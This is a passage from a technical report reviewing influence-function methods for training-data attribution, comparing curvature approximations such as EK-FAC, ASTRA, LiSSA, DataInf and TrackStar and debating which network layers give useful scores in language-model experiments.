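Wang and colleagues found that a better inverse also helps in networks too large for the exact Hessian. Their method, ASTRA, starts with the EK-FAC estimate of the inverse times the test gradient and improves it step by step. If v is the current estimate, each step replaces it with

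v − α(P + λ̃I)⁻¹[(G + λI)v − g_test],

where P is the EK-FAC matrix, λ̃ is its own damping constant and α is the step size. The expression in square brackets is zero when v is exactly (G + λI)⁻¹g_test, and each step estimates it from a small batch of training data. This is similar to LiSSA, but multiplying by the EK-FAC inverse speeds up progress in directions of low curvature. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

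Wang and colleagues gave EK-FAC and ASTRA the same damped GGN as their target, so the difference in LDS measures how much EK-FAC's approximations lower the score. They tested fully connected networks on regression and image classification, the convolutional network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and a language model. Each test used 100 random halves of the training data. ASTRA scored higher in almost all settings, with an LDS of about 0.5 in many of them.

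The largest improvement was on ResNet-9. When Wang and colleagues averaged the influence scores from several models trained with different seeds, ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions about convolutional layers, including that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated. Averaging generally helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, probably because it reduces variation between models but can't remove an error that the curvature approximation causes in all of them.

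They also tested which directions matter, using networks trained on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images. They used the EK-FAC eigenvectors to restrict the influence calculation to directions with curvature above a threshold, which ranged from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Leaving out the low-curvature directions substantially lowered the LDS. When they ran the iterative methods, the high-curvature directions converged first, but the LDS kept rising as the others converged. These results support the explanation above for why small matrix errors can be so damaging.

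Stopping LiSSA after J steps of size α implicitly adds damping of roughly 1/(αJ). ASTRA avoids much of this damping, but because it uses the GGN, its results do not measure the effect of leaving out the Hessian's residual term.

### Influence without a curvature matrix

Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse with random sampling. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a version that samples parameters near the trained model, from a distribution of the form

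p(θ) ∝ exp(−βR(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²).

β controls how strongly the samples favour a low training loss, and γ keeps them close to θ̂. The influence of a training example on a test example is the covariance of their losses across the samples. In this report's sign convention, a positive covariance means the training example is helpful, because parameters that fit it better also tend to fit the test example better.

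For a quadratic training loss with its minimum at θ̂, the samples follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix (βH + γI)⁻¹. If the two individual losses are also close to linear over the range of the samples, their covariance is approximately

(1/β) g_testᵀ(H + (γ/β)I)⁻¹ g_train.

This is the ordinary influence score with damping γ/β, apart from the constant factor 1/β. The sampled version needs neither the Fisher substitution nor a diagonal or Kronecker-factored approximation. When the loss isn't quadratic, it also includes effects that no second-derivative matrix can capture.

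Sampling introduces errors of its own. The method samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes the resulting covariance estimate as unbiased, but that requires samples from the exact distribution, and Langevin dynamics with a finite step size only approximates it. With 1,000 independent samples, an estimated correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard error of about 0.03, which could hide many of the weak influences in a large dataset. The error is larger in practice because successive samples are not independent. Directions of low curvature are the slowest to sample, because the step size must be small enough for the directions of highest curvature. Raising γ speeds this up but has the same effect as more damping.

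## Experiments on which layers to include

Only experiments can show how much last-layer influence loses by ignoring changes in the features. Most such experiments use language models. Researchers score the training examples using different layers, remove the examples with extreme scores, retrain the model and compare the results.

### The cancellation argument

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the final layer is a poor source of influence scores. Their argument uses TracIn, an attribution method from 2020 that needs no curvature matrix. It adds up gradient products at several checkpoints saved during training:

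TracIn = Σ_c η_c g_train,cᵀ g_test,c,

where η_c is the learning rate at checkpoint c. The gradients can cover the whole network or just one layer.

The trouble comes from parameters that nearly every example uses. Suppose 100 training examples each push a bias by one unit, half of them up and half down. The bias stays where it is, yet it adds 1 or −1 to the gradient product of every pair of examples. These terms can drown out the ones from parameters that only a few related examples share. Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect and measure it for a set of weights W by

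C(W) = Σ_c Σᵢ η_c ‖∇_W L(zᵢ)‖ / Σ_c ‖W_{c+1} − W_c‖.

The numerator adds up how hard the individual examples push on the weights, and the denominator adds up how far the weights move.

In a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic, the ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. To test whether this difference affected the scores, the researchers removed the training examples that TracIn ranked as most helpful or most harmful to a test example, retrained the network, and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. Leaving the 102 biases out of TracIn made the removals more effective. The fall in probability after removing helpful examples grew from 0.036 to 0.065, and the rise after removing harmful ones grew from 0.011 to 0.046.

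They then compared layers, leaving out the biases throughout.

| Layer | Average cosine between two examples' gradients | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
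| All | – | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

Removing the examples identified as harmful using the last layer alone made the correct class less likely, when it should have become more likely. Using only the first layer worked about as well as using all the layers. The two layers with the least cancellation gave the best scores, but four layers of one network are not enough to show that less cancellation was the reason.

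### Scores from the word embeddings

The first layer of a language model stores a vector θ_w for each word w. A sentence has non-zero gradients only for the words it contains, so the word-embedding version of TracIn, called TracIn-WE, is a sum over the words that two sentences share. At each checkpoint it is

Σ_w (∂L(z_train)/∂θ_w)ᵀ (∂L(z_test)/∂θ_w).

The term for a shared word also depends on context, because each gradient passes back through all the layers above. For "not", the term was 0.34 when both examples used the word as a negation and −0.05 when one used it in "not only". Sentences with no words in common still share the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input.

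Yeh and colleagues tested TracIn-WE on BERT models they had fine-tuned to detect toxic comments and classify news. They removed between 10 and 100 of the 50,000 training examples and averaged over ten retraining runs each time. The table gives the average change in the probability of the correct class.

| Score | Toxicity, helpful removed | Toxicity, harmful removed | News, helpful removed | News, harmful removed |
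|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer influence function | −0.008 | 0.014 | −0.018 | 0.033 |
| Last-layer representer points | −0.008 | 0.021 | −0.016 | 0.028 |
| Last-layer TracIn | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.021 | 0.028 |
| Word overlap | −0.067 | 0.063 | −0.090 | 0.072 |
| TracIn-WE | −0.100 | 0.149 | −0.166 | 0.130 |

TracIn-WE's advantage is clear, since the standard deviations were at most 0.007. The advantage was also large on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. It was much smaller on toxic comments with RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, and the standard deviations there were about 0.02.

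Another test used 40 wrong toxicity predictions that were close to the borderline. Retraining without the 50 most harmful training examples corrected 73% of these predictions when the examples were ranked with a faster version of TracIn-WE, and 33% when they were ranked with last-layer influence. Retraining without removing anything corrected 30%, so the last-layer scores hardly helped.

The last-layer influence function did no better here than last-layer TracIn, even though it includes the inverse Hessian. The inverse Hessian should reduce the cancellation problem, because a parameter that every example uses tends to have high curvature. Leaving out curvature therefore doesn't seem to explain the last layer's poor results.

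Yeh and colleagues also suggest that the final features are too compressed to show which sentences are alike. One training example was among the 20 most helpful or 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments. The word-overlap score in the table keeps the loss terms of last-layer TracIn but replaces feature similarity with a standard measure of shared words. It did much better on both tasks, which supports this explanation, although it did not help on MNLI.

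Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, found a similar loss of detail when they compared features directly. They randomly merged the classes of existing datasets into two groups and trained networks to tell the groups apart. They then checked whether the training example most similar to a test example came from the same original class. With cosine similarity, the original classes matched 64% of the time using the last hidden layer and 74% using all hidden layers together. When they kept the original classes for training, the last layer did slightly better, at 89% compared with 87%. The final features keep the distinctions that the network needs for its task and lose some of the others. The experiment tests whether an explanation looks sensible, not whether removing the training example would change the prediction.

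### A test with mislabeled examples

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, compared layers on the different task of finding mislabeled training examples. They used eight datasets from the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples each, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They fine-tuned four models with between 355 million and 7 billion parameters, training only a classification head and LoRA modules (small low-rank matrices added to the attention layers). They scored each training example by its average influence on up to 500 validation examples, removed the 30% with the lowest scores, retrained, and measured test accuracy. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

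They computed the scores with TracIn at a single checkpoint, the cosine of the two gradients, and DataInf, which adds a rough curvature correction based on the empirical Fisher. The table shows how often each group of layers led to higher accuracy than the alternatives in matched runs, first for TracIn and then for DataInf. They could not run DataInf on the word embeddings.

| Layers | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
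|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.40 / – | 0.50 / – |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.53 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.39 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
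| Classification head | 0.17 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

The classification head ranked last or tied for last in every case except DataInf on RoBERTa-Large. These results agree with Yeh and colleagues about the last layer but not about the first, because the word embeddings ranked first only for TracIn on RoBERTa-Large.

In Vitel and Chhabra's experiments, the best layers for computing scores were in the first half of Llama and Mistral, and DataInf did best in the last quarter of RoBERTa-Large. They conclude that middle attention layers are best, which summarizes the table only loosely. In a further test on Qwen and Mistral, they checked whether the scores matched test questions with training examples of the same type, such as grammar or mathematics problems. The best layers in this test were usually around the 20th to 24th, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral, so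 the results on one task would not have identified the best layers for the other.

On Llama, no group of layers beat removing 30% of the examples at random. Vitel and Chhabra did beat random removal by using the cosine score on one LoRA module in the eighth or ninth layer and changing how they combined the scores. However, they chose those modules by checking which ones found the most flipped labels, and someone with a real dataset wouldn't know which labels were wrong.

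### Cancellation as a predictor

The embeddings had the lowest cancellation ratio in all three models for which Vitel and Chhabra report it, as the original argument predicts. But the ratio was a poor predictor of which scores would work. Its Spearman correlation with test accuracy after filtering ranged from −0.4 to 0.3 across models and methods. To be a useful warning sign, it would need a strong negative correlation. The share of mislabeled examples that a score caught was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores.

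Llama is the clearest counterexample. Its classification head had a ratio of 3.1, almost as low as the embeddings' 2.9, but gave the worst scores. The first quarter of its attention layers had the highest ratio, 8.4, and gave some of the best scores.

Vitel and Chhabra also prove that including a weight with extreme cancellation can separate a mislabeled example from a correct one more clearly. Suppose the mislabeled example has gradient (1, −2) on two weights and the correct one has (−0.5, 2), so their gradients cancel completely on the second weight. For a validation example with gradient (−1, 1), the first weight alone gives the mislabeled example a score of −1 and the correct one 0.5, while both weights together give −3 and 2.5. But if the validation gradient is (−1, −1), both weights together give 1 and −1.5, which ranks the examples in the wrong order, so the theorem shows only that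 cancellation isn't always harmful.

A more basic reason to doubt the ratio is that the influence formula can be exact even when cancellation is complete. At an unpenalised minimum, the training gradients sum to zero in every layer, but the formula still gives the exact derivative if the Hessian is invertible.

Vitel and Chhabra's rebuttal also has weaknesses. They measured cancellation at one checkpoint rather than throughout training, and they froze the word embeddings during fine-tuning. Yeh and colleagues trained the embeddings in their main experiments, so the two studies tested the first layer under different conditions.

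### Averaging and voting

A training example has a separate score for each combination of validation example and layer. The usual method averages these scores, so a few very large ones can decide the result. Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives, both of which ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong. The first replaces each score with its rank and adds up the ranks. The second uses voting. For each combination of validation example and layer, the training example with the lowest score gets k votes, the next gets k − 1, and so on down to zero. The training examples with the most votes are the ones to remove.

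Voting made a large difference on Mistral. The table gives Mistral's test accuracy in percent, averaged over the eight datasets. For comparison, random removal gave 73.6%, and removing all the flipped examples, plus enough correct ones to make up 30%, gave 81.9%.

| Layers | TracIn, average | TracIn, vote | DataInf, average | DataInf, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 74.2 | 77.6 | – | – |
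| First quarter of attention layers | 75.2 | 78.6 | 74.9 | 78.8 |
| Second quarter | 73.3 | 78.2 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| Third quarter | 70.8 | 77.7 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| Last quarter | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.7 | 77.5 |
| Classification head | 70.2 | 77.7 | 69.8 | 77.1 |
| All | 70.2 | 78.3 | 73.6 | 78.2 |

With averaging, filtering by the classification head's scores did worse than removing examples at random, but with voting it came within two percentage points of the best layers. The last layer therefore contained information about which labels were wrong, but averaging obscured it.

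Since the head improved this much on its own, most of its gain must come from combining validation examples differently rather than from combining layers. Ignoring the wrongly predicted validation examples can't fully explain the gain, because ranking also ignores them and left the head at about 70%. Averaging TracIn over all layers did no better than using the head alone, and larger gradients in the head may have dominated that average.

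Voting does not always help. It lowered accuracy for the cosine score on Mistral. On Llama it raised accuracy for TracIn on the head from 68.9% to 71.7%, still well below the 76.3% from random removal.

### Agreement between layers

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) had earlier found more favourable results for the last layer in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They computed influence for BERT with the top five layers and with only the final linear layer, and the two rankings of the training examples were highly correlated. The five-layer calculation took about five minutes per test example, while the last-layer calculation took less than a hundredth of a second.

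A high correlation with the ranking from the top five layers does not show that either ranking is accurate, and it gives no information about the lower layers, which did best in most of the later tests. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimated the inverse Hessian using LiSSA with a large scaling factor, which may have added a lot of implicit damping. Such damping could also explain why leaving out the Hessian hardly changed their rankings.

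The last-layer scores were tested by retraining. Removing the 500 most influential examples lowered the probability of the originally predicted class by 0.53 on movie reviews and 0.41 on MNLI, compared with 0.02 and 0.03 for random removal. Removing only 50 lowered it by 0.05 and 0.04, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 for random removal. The scores could identify a large group of examples that mattered together, but they were much less reliable for picking out a few.

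Last-layer scores have done better at measuring an example's effect on its own loss. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use them to predict which training examples are most exposed to membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. For linear regression on Gaussian data with n examples and p features, they show that leaving an example out raises its expected loss by approximately

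2ε²h/(n − p).

Here ε is the example's error under the true model, and h measures how unusual its features are. The most exposed examples have unusual features and are hard to predict.

For deep networks, Dorseuil and colleagues estimate each example's influence on itself using only the last layer, because they consider full-network estimates often unreliable and think they take too much computation. They check the scores against attacks that train many models on different parts of the data, so the target reflects retraining of the whole network. The scores identified the most exposed examples better than training loss or gradient size did, and computing them requires only one trained model and very little extra time. The last layer also suits this task because freezing the lower layers can never overestimate an example's influence on itself when the Hessian is positive definite.

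### Finding bad labels and predicting retraining

A score can help find mislabeled examples without predicting the effect of removing them. Vitel and Chhabra froze the word embeddings, so removing a training example could not change them, and its true influence through them was zero. Yet they could use the embedding scores, with voting, to find enough flipped labels to raise Mistral's accuracy four points above what random removal achieved. Their results can guide dataset cleaning, but they don't show which layers an influence function needs to predict the effect of retraining.

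The deletion tests by Yeh and colleagues come closer to answering that question, but they cover only the examples with the most extreme scores. Both studies also rely mainly on gradient products, although DataInf includes some curvature, treating layers separately. Neither study compares the last layer with the whole network using accurate curvature for both, so a layer that does badly in these tests might do better with a more accurate inverse of the curvature matrix.

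None of this is evidence against last-layer influence when only the last layer was trained. A linear probe, for example, is a linear classifier fitted to the features of a frozen network, so the last-layer score covers every parameter that can change. Yeh and colleagues note that their findings may not apply when only the last layer is fine-tuned.

The last-layer score can also be a good approximation if the lower layers were trained on the example for only a few steps at a small learning rate, because removing the example then hardly changes the features. But LoRA fine-tuning also trains modules inside the network on the example, so an influence function for such a model should include those modules along with the head.

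## Tests of curvature approximations in large networks

Nobody can invert the exact Hessian of a language model with billions of parameters, or retrain such a model thousands of times to measure the LDS. Researchers instead compare approximations with one another, using targets that are easier to measure. Some check agreement with the proximal Bregman response function, while others count how many retrieved training examples look relevant or how many mislabeled examples the scores identify. The ranking of the methods depends on the target.

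### What each method inverts

Gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so no inversion is needed. The score is the dot product of the two gradients or their cosine. Many papers call this Hessian-free scoring.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed TrackStar for a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar compresses each gradient with a random projection, then averages the outer products of the compressed gradients to get a compressed empirical Fisher. It mixes this matrix with one computed the same way from the test queries. The mixture suppresses gradient directions that many queries share, such as those that come from the wording of a question template.

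DataInf starts from a layer's damped empirical Fisher, (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI. Instead of inverting this average, it inverts the matrix for each example separately and averages the inverses:

(1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (I − gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)).

The right-hand side needs only dot products, but swapping the average and the inverse can cause a large error. Suppose half the examples have a gradient of 1 along some direction, the other half have zero, and λ = 0.01. The average curvature is 0.5, so the damped inverse is 1/0.51 ≈ 2. DataInf instead averages 1/1.01 and 1/0.01, which gives about 50. The average of the inverses is always at least as large as the inverse of the average, so DataInf often corrects too weakly for curvature and never too strongly.

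HyperINF, the method by Zhou and colleagues, uses a generalised Fisher, a single dense matrix A that applies to every column of a layer's gradient. It inverts A with Schulz's iteration, which replaces an estimate X of the inverse with X(2I − AX). Each step squares the error I − AX, so an error of 0.9 in some direction falls to about 10⁻⁴⁷ after ten steps, compared with 0.35 after ten steps of LiSSA. The iteration multiplies whole matrices, which is feasible only because A is small.

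Zhou and colleagues report that HyperINF beat the other methods they tested at finding mislabeled data and at selecting data for fine-tuning. They attribute this to its more accurate second-order information. But HyperINF changes both the matrix and how it is inverted, so the comparison does not show which change helped. Inverting the matrix more precisely cannot correct errors in the matrix itself.

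K-FAC and EK-FAC approximate the true Fisher layer by layer. They are the only methods in this group designed to use labels sampled from the model, although some implementations use the observed labels instead.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues were the first to compute influence functions for models with tens of billions of parameters. The largest models in earlier applications were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. Grosse's team used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and set the damping to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue.

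They included only the weights of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention weights, embeddings and other parameters as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested a similar restriction on a small language model with 1.18 million MLP parameters and 0.39 million attention parameters. Leaving out the attention weights lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative drop of 14.5%. The paper concludes that attention contributes only 14.5% of the total influence, but the drop in accuracy doesn't measure attention's share of the influence.

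Transformers complicate K-FAC because a layer's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a sequence. With 512 tokens, the curvature along a given direction is 512 times that of a single token if the tokens' gradients are independent with mean zero, and 512² times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues computed the Kronecker axes as if the tokens were independent, then measured the curvature along each axis using the gradient of the whole sequence. This second step, the eigenvalue correction, therefore also accounts for some of the correlation between tokens.

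The tests of EK-FAC compared its scores with the proximal Bregman response function, because retraining would have taken too much computation. They covered small regression and image networks, using 500 random training examples, and the 810-million-parameter language model, using five queries. EK-FAC and LiSSA agreed with the target about equally well, and both did better than plain gradient products. For the language model, the top sequences from EK-FAC shared words with the query, while those from gradient products had no noticeable relationship to it.

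This is good evidence that curvature improves the estimates, but only when the target is the proximal Bregman response function. That function's exact curvature is the damped GGN, which suits both EK-FAC and LiSSA. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the function predicts actual retraining or repeat the validation on their three larger models.

EK-FAC greatly reduced the computation needed for the inverse. LiSSA has to solve a new problem for every query, whereas EK-FAC is fitted once per model and then needs only matrix multiplications. The fit takes a lot of memory, though. For a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs, the stored matrices have 5.25 times as many entries as the layer has weights. For the largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each layer into smaller blocks.

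The training gradients then became the main expense. Computing them for the whole pretraining corpus would have cost as much as pretraining itself, which they put at millions of dollars, and a simple implementation would repeat this for every query. They tried two ways around the problem:

- **Filtering:** they kept the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This misses sequences that are related only in theme, which were common among the top results for the 52-billion-parameter model.
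- **Query batching:** they computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries. To fit the queries in memory, they stored each one as a rank-32 matrix, which hardly changed the scores.

With batching, the search covered at least 10 million sequences, only a fraction of the corpus. *LoRIF* (2026) also treats storing or recomputing training gradients as a bottleneck separate from curvature. TrackStar's compressed gradients can be reused for any number of later queries, but storing them for 365 million passages took 87 terabytes.

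### Retraining without a grammatical pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find the training sentences that taught a model something specific. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each grammatical pattern, they followed these steps:

1. Filter out the training sentences that contain the pattern.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus.
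3. Keep the test cases that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank 5 million training sentences by influence on each test case, and measure what percentage of the top ten contain the pattern.

Each test case pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. The subtraction cancels much of the influence that comes from what the two sentences have in common.

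Removing the sentences usually had a clear effect. At 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on reflexive pronouns fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, about the 50% expected from guessing. The table shows the percentage of top-ten sentences that contained each pattern at the same token budget.

| Pattern | Test cases | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns ("himself") | 354 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |
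| Negative polarity items ("anymore") | 33 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 69 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Question word order ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |

K-FAC did best on all four patterns, averaging 54%, compared with 40% for each of the other methods. Sindlinger and colleagues describe gradient similarity as consistently the weakest, but TrackStar did much worse than gradient similarity on question word order.

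TrackStar's mixing step may explain that failure. It suppresses directions that the queries share, and in this test the queries share the pattern the method is supposed to find. Queries about facts share a template but differ in the people and places they mention, so suppressing the template should help. TrackStar did do best on facts, with K-FAC close behind.

The scores for facts were still low. A sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France. The best precision was 35% for the model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for the one trained on Wikipedia. But some misses may not be mistakes, because a sentence that mentions only one of the entities can still make an answer more likely. Such sentences made up 66% of the top sentences that K-FAC found for the Wikipedia model.

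The retraining showed that each group of filtered sentences mattered as a whole, but not that removing the ten highest-ranked sentences would have more effect than removing ten others. Matching words can also be enough to score well. BM25, a standard search method that only compares words, reached 100% on reflexive pronouns and about equalled K-FAC on question word order, though it did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. The filters also made errors, and in a hand-checked sample, only 62% of the sentences that the question filter selected had the pattern.

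K-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity is evidence that curvature helps, because both methods used compressed, normalised gradients. Its advantage over TrackStar is harder to interpret because K-FAC fits the true Fisher before compression, while TrackStar fits an empirical Fisher after compression and mixes in the queries.

The choice of labels may matter least of these differences. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, compared the true and empirical Fisher within EK-FAC on one published model and concluded that the choice did not materially affect its results, which depend only on rankings. The conclusion is plausible for a language model trained on far more text than it can memorise, because its predictions can roughly match the real frequencies of the next token. The empirical Fisher is much less suitable for a classifier that has fitted every training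 label.

### Why correcting the eigenvalues made no clear difference

Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC for their main results because EK-FAC, which corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues, brought no clear gain. With the damping at a tenth of the mean eigenvalue, average precision over the four patterns was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC. With the damping at a hundredth, it was 55.4% for EK-FAC and 55.0% for K-FAC. The correction did improve the LDS in most of the small networks that Hong and colleagues tested.

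Damping could account for much of the contrast. Suppose the true curvature in some direction is 0.01 times the mean eigenvalue and K-FAC estimates 0.001. Without damping, K-FAC's inverse would be ten times too large. With damping of 0.1, it would be only 9% too large. Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse with a small threshold instead of damping, so errors in low-curvature directions mattered much more. However, with damping of 0.01, the inverse in this example would still be 82% too large, yet the two methods performed about equally well at that setting.

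Unit normalisation may also hide differences. Sindlinger and colleagues scored each pair of examples by

g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train / √(g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_test × g_trainᵀ H⁻¹ g_train),

with the approximate matrix in place of H. If K-FAC doubles all the influences of one training example, including its influence on itself, the numerator doubles but the denominator grows by a factor of √2, so the example's scores for test cases are only about 1.4 times too large. Like RelatIF, this score does not rank examples by the predicted effect of removing them. The LDS experiments by Hong and colleagues tested predictions of that effect.

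Compression is a less convincing explanation. Sindlinger and colleagues reduced the gradient of each weight matrix to 64 × 64 numbers, about a thousandth of the original size for the largest MLP matrices. On 16 test pairs per pattern, they compared the compressed scores with scores from query batching, which does not use random projections. The rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.75, so how the gradients were stored changed the rankings considerably. But K-FAC and EK-FAC had rank correlations of at least 0.97 when they stored the gradients the same way.

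The same comparison shows that the test is coarse. Query batching produced very different rankings, yet its precision was always within six percentage points of the best method's. Two methods can both find ten sentences with the right pattern but disagree about which sentences matter most. The test's coarseness can't be the whole explanation either, since K-FAC and EK-FAC produced almost the same rankings. EK-FAC's correction may matter less in these models, or the damping and normalisation may remove most of its effect. An LDS test with less damping and no normalisation would help distinguish these explanations.

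### The case for leaving out curvature

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that adding curvature often made little difference. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, and checked how often the highest-ranked training example came from the expected category. For a harmful answer, for example, the expected category was the harmful examples they had mixed into the data. The table gives the percentage for Llama, then for Mistral.

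| Task | Gradient similarity | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1 / 21.2 | 0.3 / 21.2 | 7.3 / 10.0 | 97.7 / 96.0 |
| Emotions | 26.7 / 43.8 | 27.2 / 43.7 | 33.2 / 35.5 | 88.5 / 92.2 |
| Grammatical transformations | 14.0 / 54.0 | 15.0 / 54.1 | 39.0 / 32.0 | 100 / 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 / 94.0 | 98.0 / 94.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 | 100 / 100 |

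LiSSA gave almost the same results as gradient similarity. DataInf did better than both on Llama but usually worse on Mistral. Representation similarity, which compares the models' activations and uses no gradients, did best throughout. Representation similarity also did best on the emotion and grammar tasks when Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on the examples each method selected.

They explain the similarity between LiSSA and plain gradients with a theorem. They argue that if the Hessian has low rank compared with the number of parameters, the damped inverse is close to I/λ, so it only rescales the gradient product. But low rank is not enough, because in a direction with curvature 1, damping of 0.01 makes the inverse 0.99, whereas I/λ gives 100. The approximation holds in the many directions with no curvature, but training gradients tend to lie in the directions with curvature,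 and with the empirical Fisher they lie entirely within them. The inverse is close to I/λ in all directions only if the damping is much larger than the largest eigenvalue.

Stopping LiSSA early can have the same effect as strong damping. The results therefore show that LiSSA, as Li and colleagues ran it, corrected very little for curvature, but they do not show that an accurate inverse would be equally unhelpful.

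Li and colleagues also object that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful data and on benign data moved its parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but harmful requests succeeded 91% of the time after the harmful data and 0.5% of the time after the benign data. This is a problem for a score based only on distance, but an influence score also multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient, so two changes of the same length can have very different predicted effects.

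Gradient similarity nevertheless requires little computation, since it needs no fitting pass over the training data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments in which it often matched EK-FAC. Normalising the gradients can matter more than correcting for curvature. When Chang and colleagues searched for sentences that support a fact, normalisation alone raised the average reciprocal rank of the first correct sentence from 0.064 to 0.266, where 1 would mean that a correct sentence always came first. Without normalisation, long or repetitive passages with large gradients can dominate the results.

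Some methods avoid the Hessian but still account for curvature. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* presents one such method, which captures curvature through samples that reflect the shape of the loss. It doesn't require fitting a curvature matrix first, so it is most attractive when there are only a few queries.

### Mislabeled examples as a test

Finding mislabeled examples is a common benchmark but a poor test of curvature approximations. *DataInf* (2023) compared its method with gradient similarity, LiSSA and an exact influence calculation on four language datasets. DataInf found mislabeled examples better than gradient similarity and LiSSA, and as well as or better than the exact calculation. On one dataset, it computed 4,500 influence values in 13 seconds, while LiSSA took 70 seconds and the exact method took more than three hours.

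DataInf can detect wrong labels better than the exact influence scores it approximates, but not because it measures influence more accurately. The paper suggests that correctly labeled but ambiguous examples can also have a large influence, so the exact scores are not designed to single out wrong labels. DataInf's weaker curvature correction may suit this task better.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in samples of 1,000 images and found that several attribution methods detected the flipped labels about equally well. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) found that detection by gradient similarity, TracIn and LiSSA also depends on which change to training the score is meant to predict. A difference in detection rates may therefore have nothing to do with the inverse Hessian.

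Zhu and Cangelosi argue on theoretical grounds that EK-FAC is much more accurate for large models than LiSSA, which stops early and uses small batches. Their bound for EK-FAC depends only on the error in its eigenvalues and assumes that the Kronecker axes are the true eigenvectors of the GGN. If they were, the corrected eigenvalues would also be exact, apart from sampling noise, and EK-FAC would have no approximation error. In practice, its error comes mainly from incorrect axes, which the bound does not include. The validation by Grosse and colleagues, in which the two methods did about equally well, is better evidence.

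Zhu and Cangelosi also ranked the MNIST digits by each image's influence on its own loss. They judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabeled or ambiguous. This makes the score useful for checking a dataset by hand, but ranking by training loss would probably find many of the same images.

### An indirect test of the diagonal

The closest thing to a test of the entry-wise diagonal in a large model comes from Chang and colleagues. In their full method, they divide each gradient entry by √Vⱼ before compressing it, where Vⱼ is the optimiser's running estimate of that entry's squared gradient. Multiplying two such gradients gives

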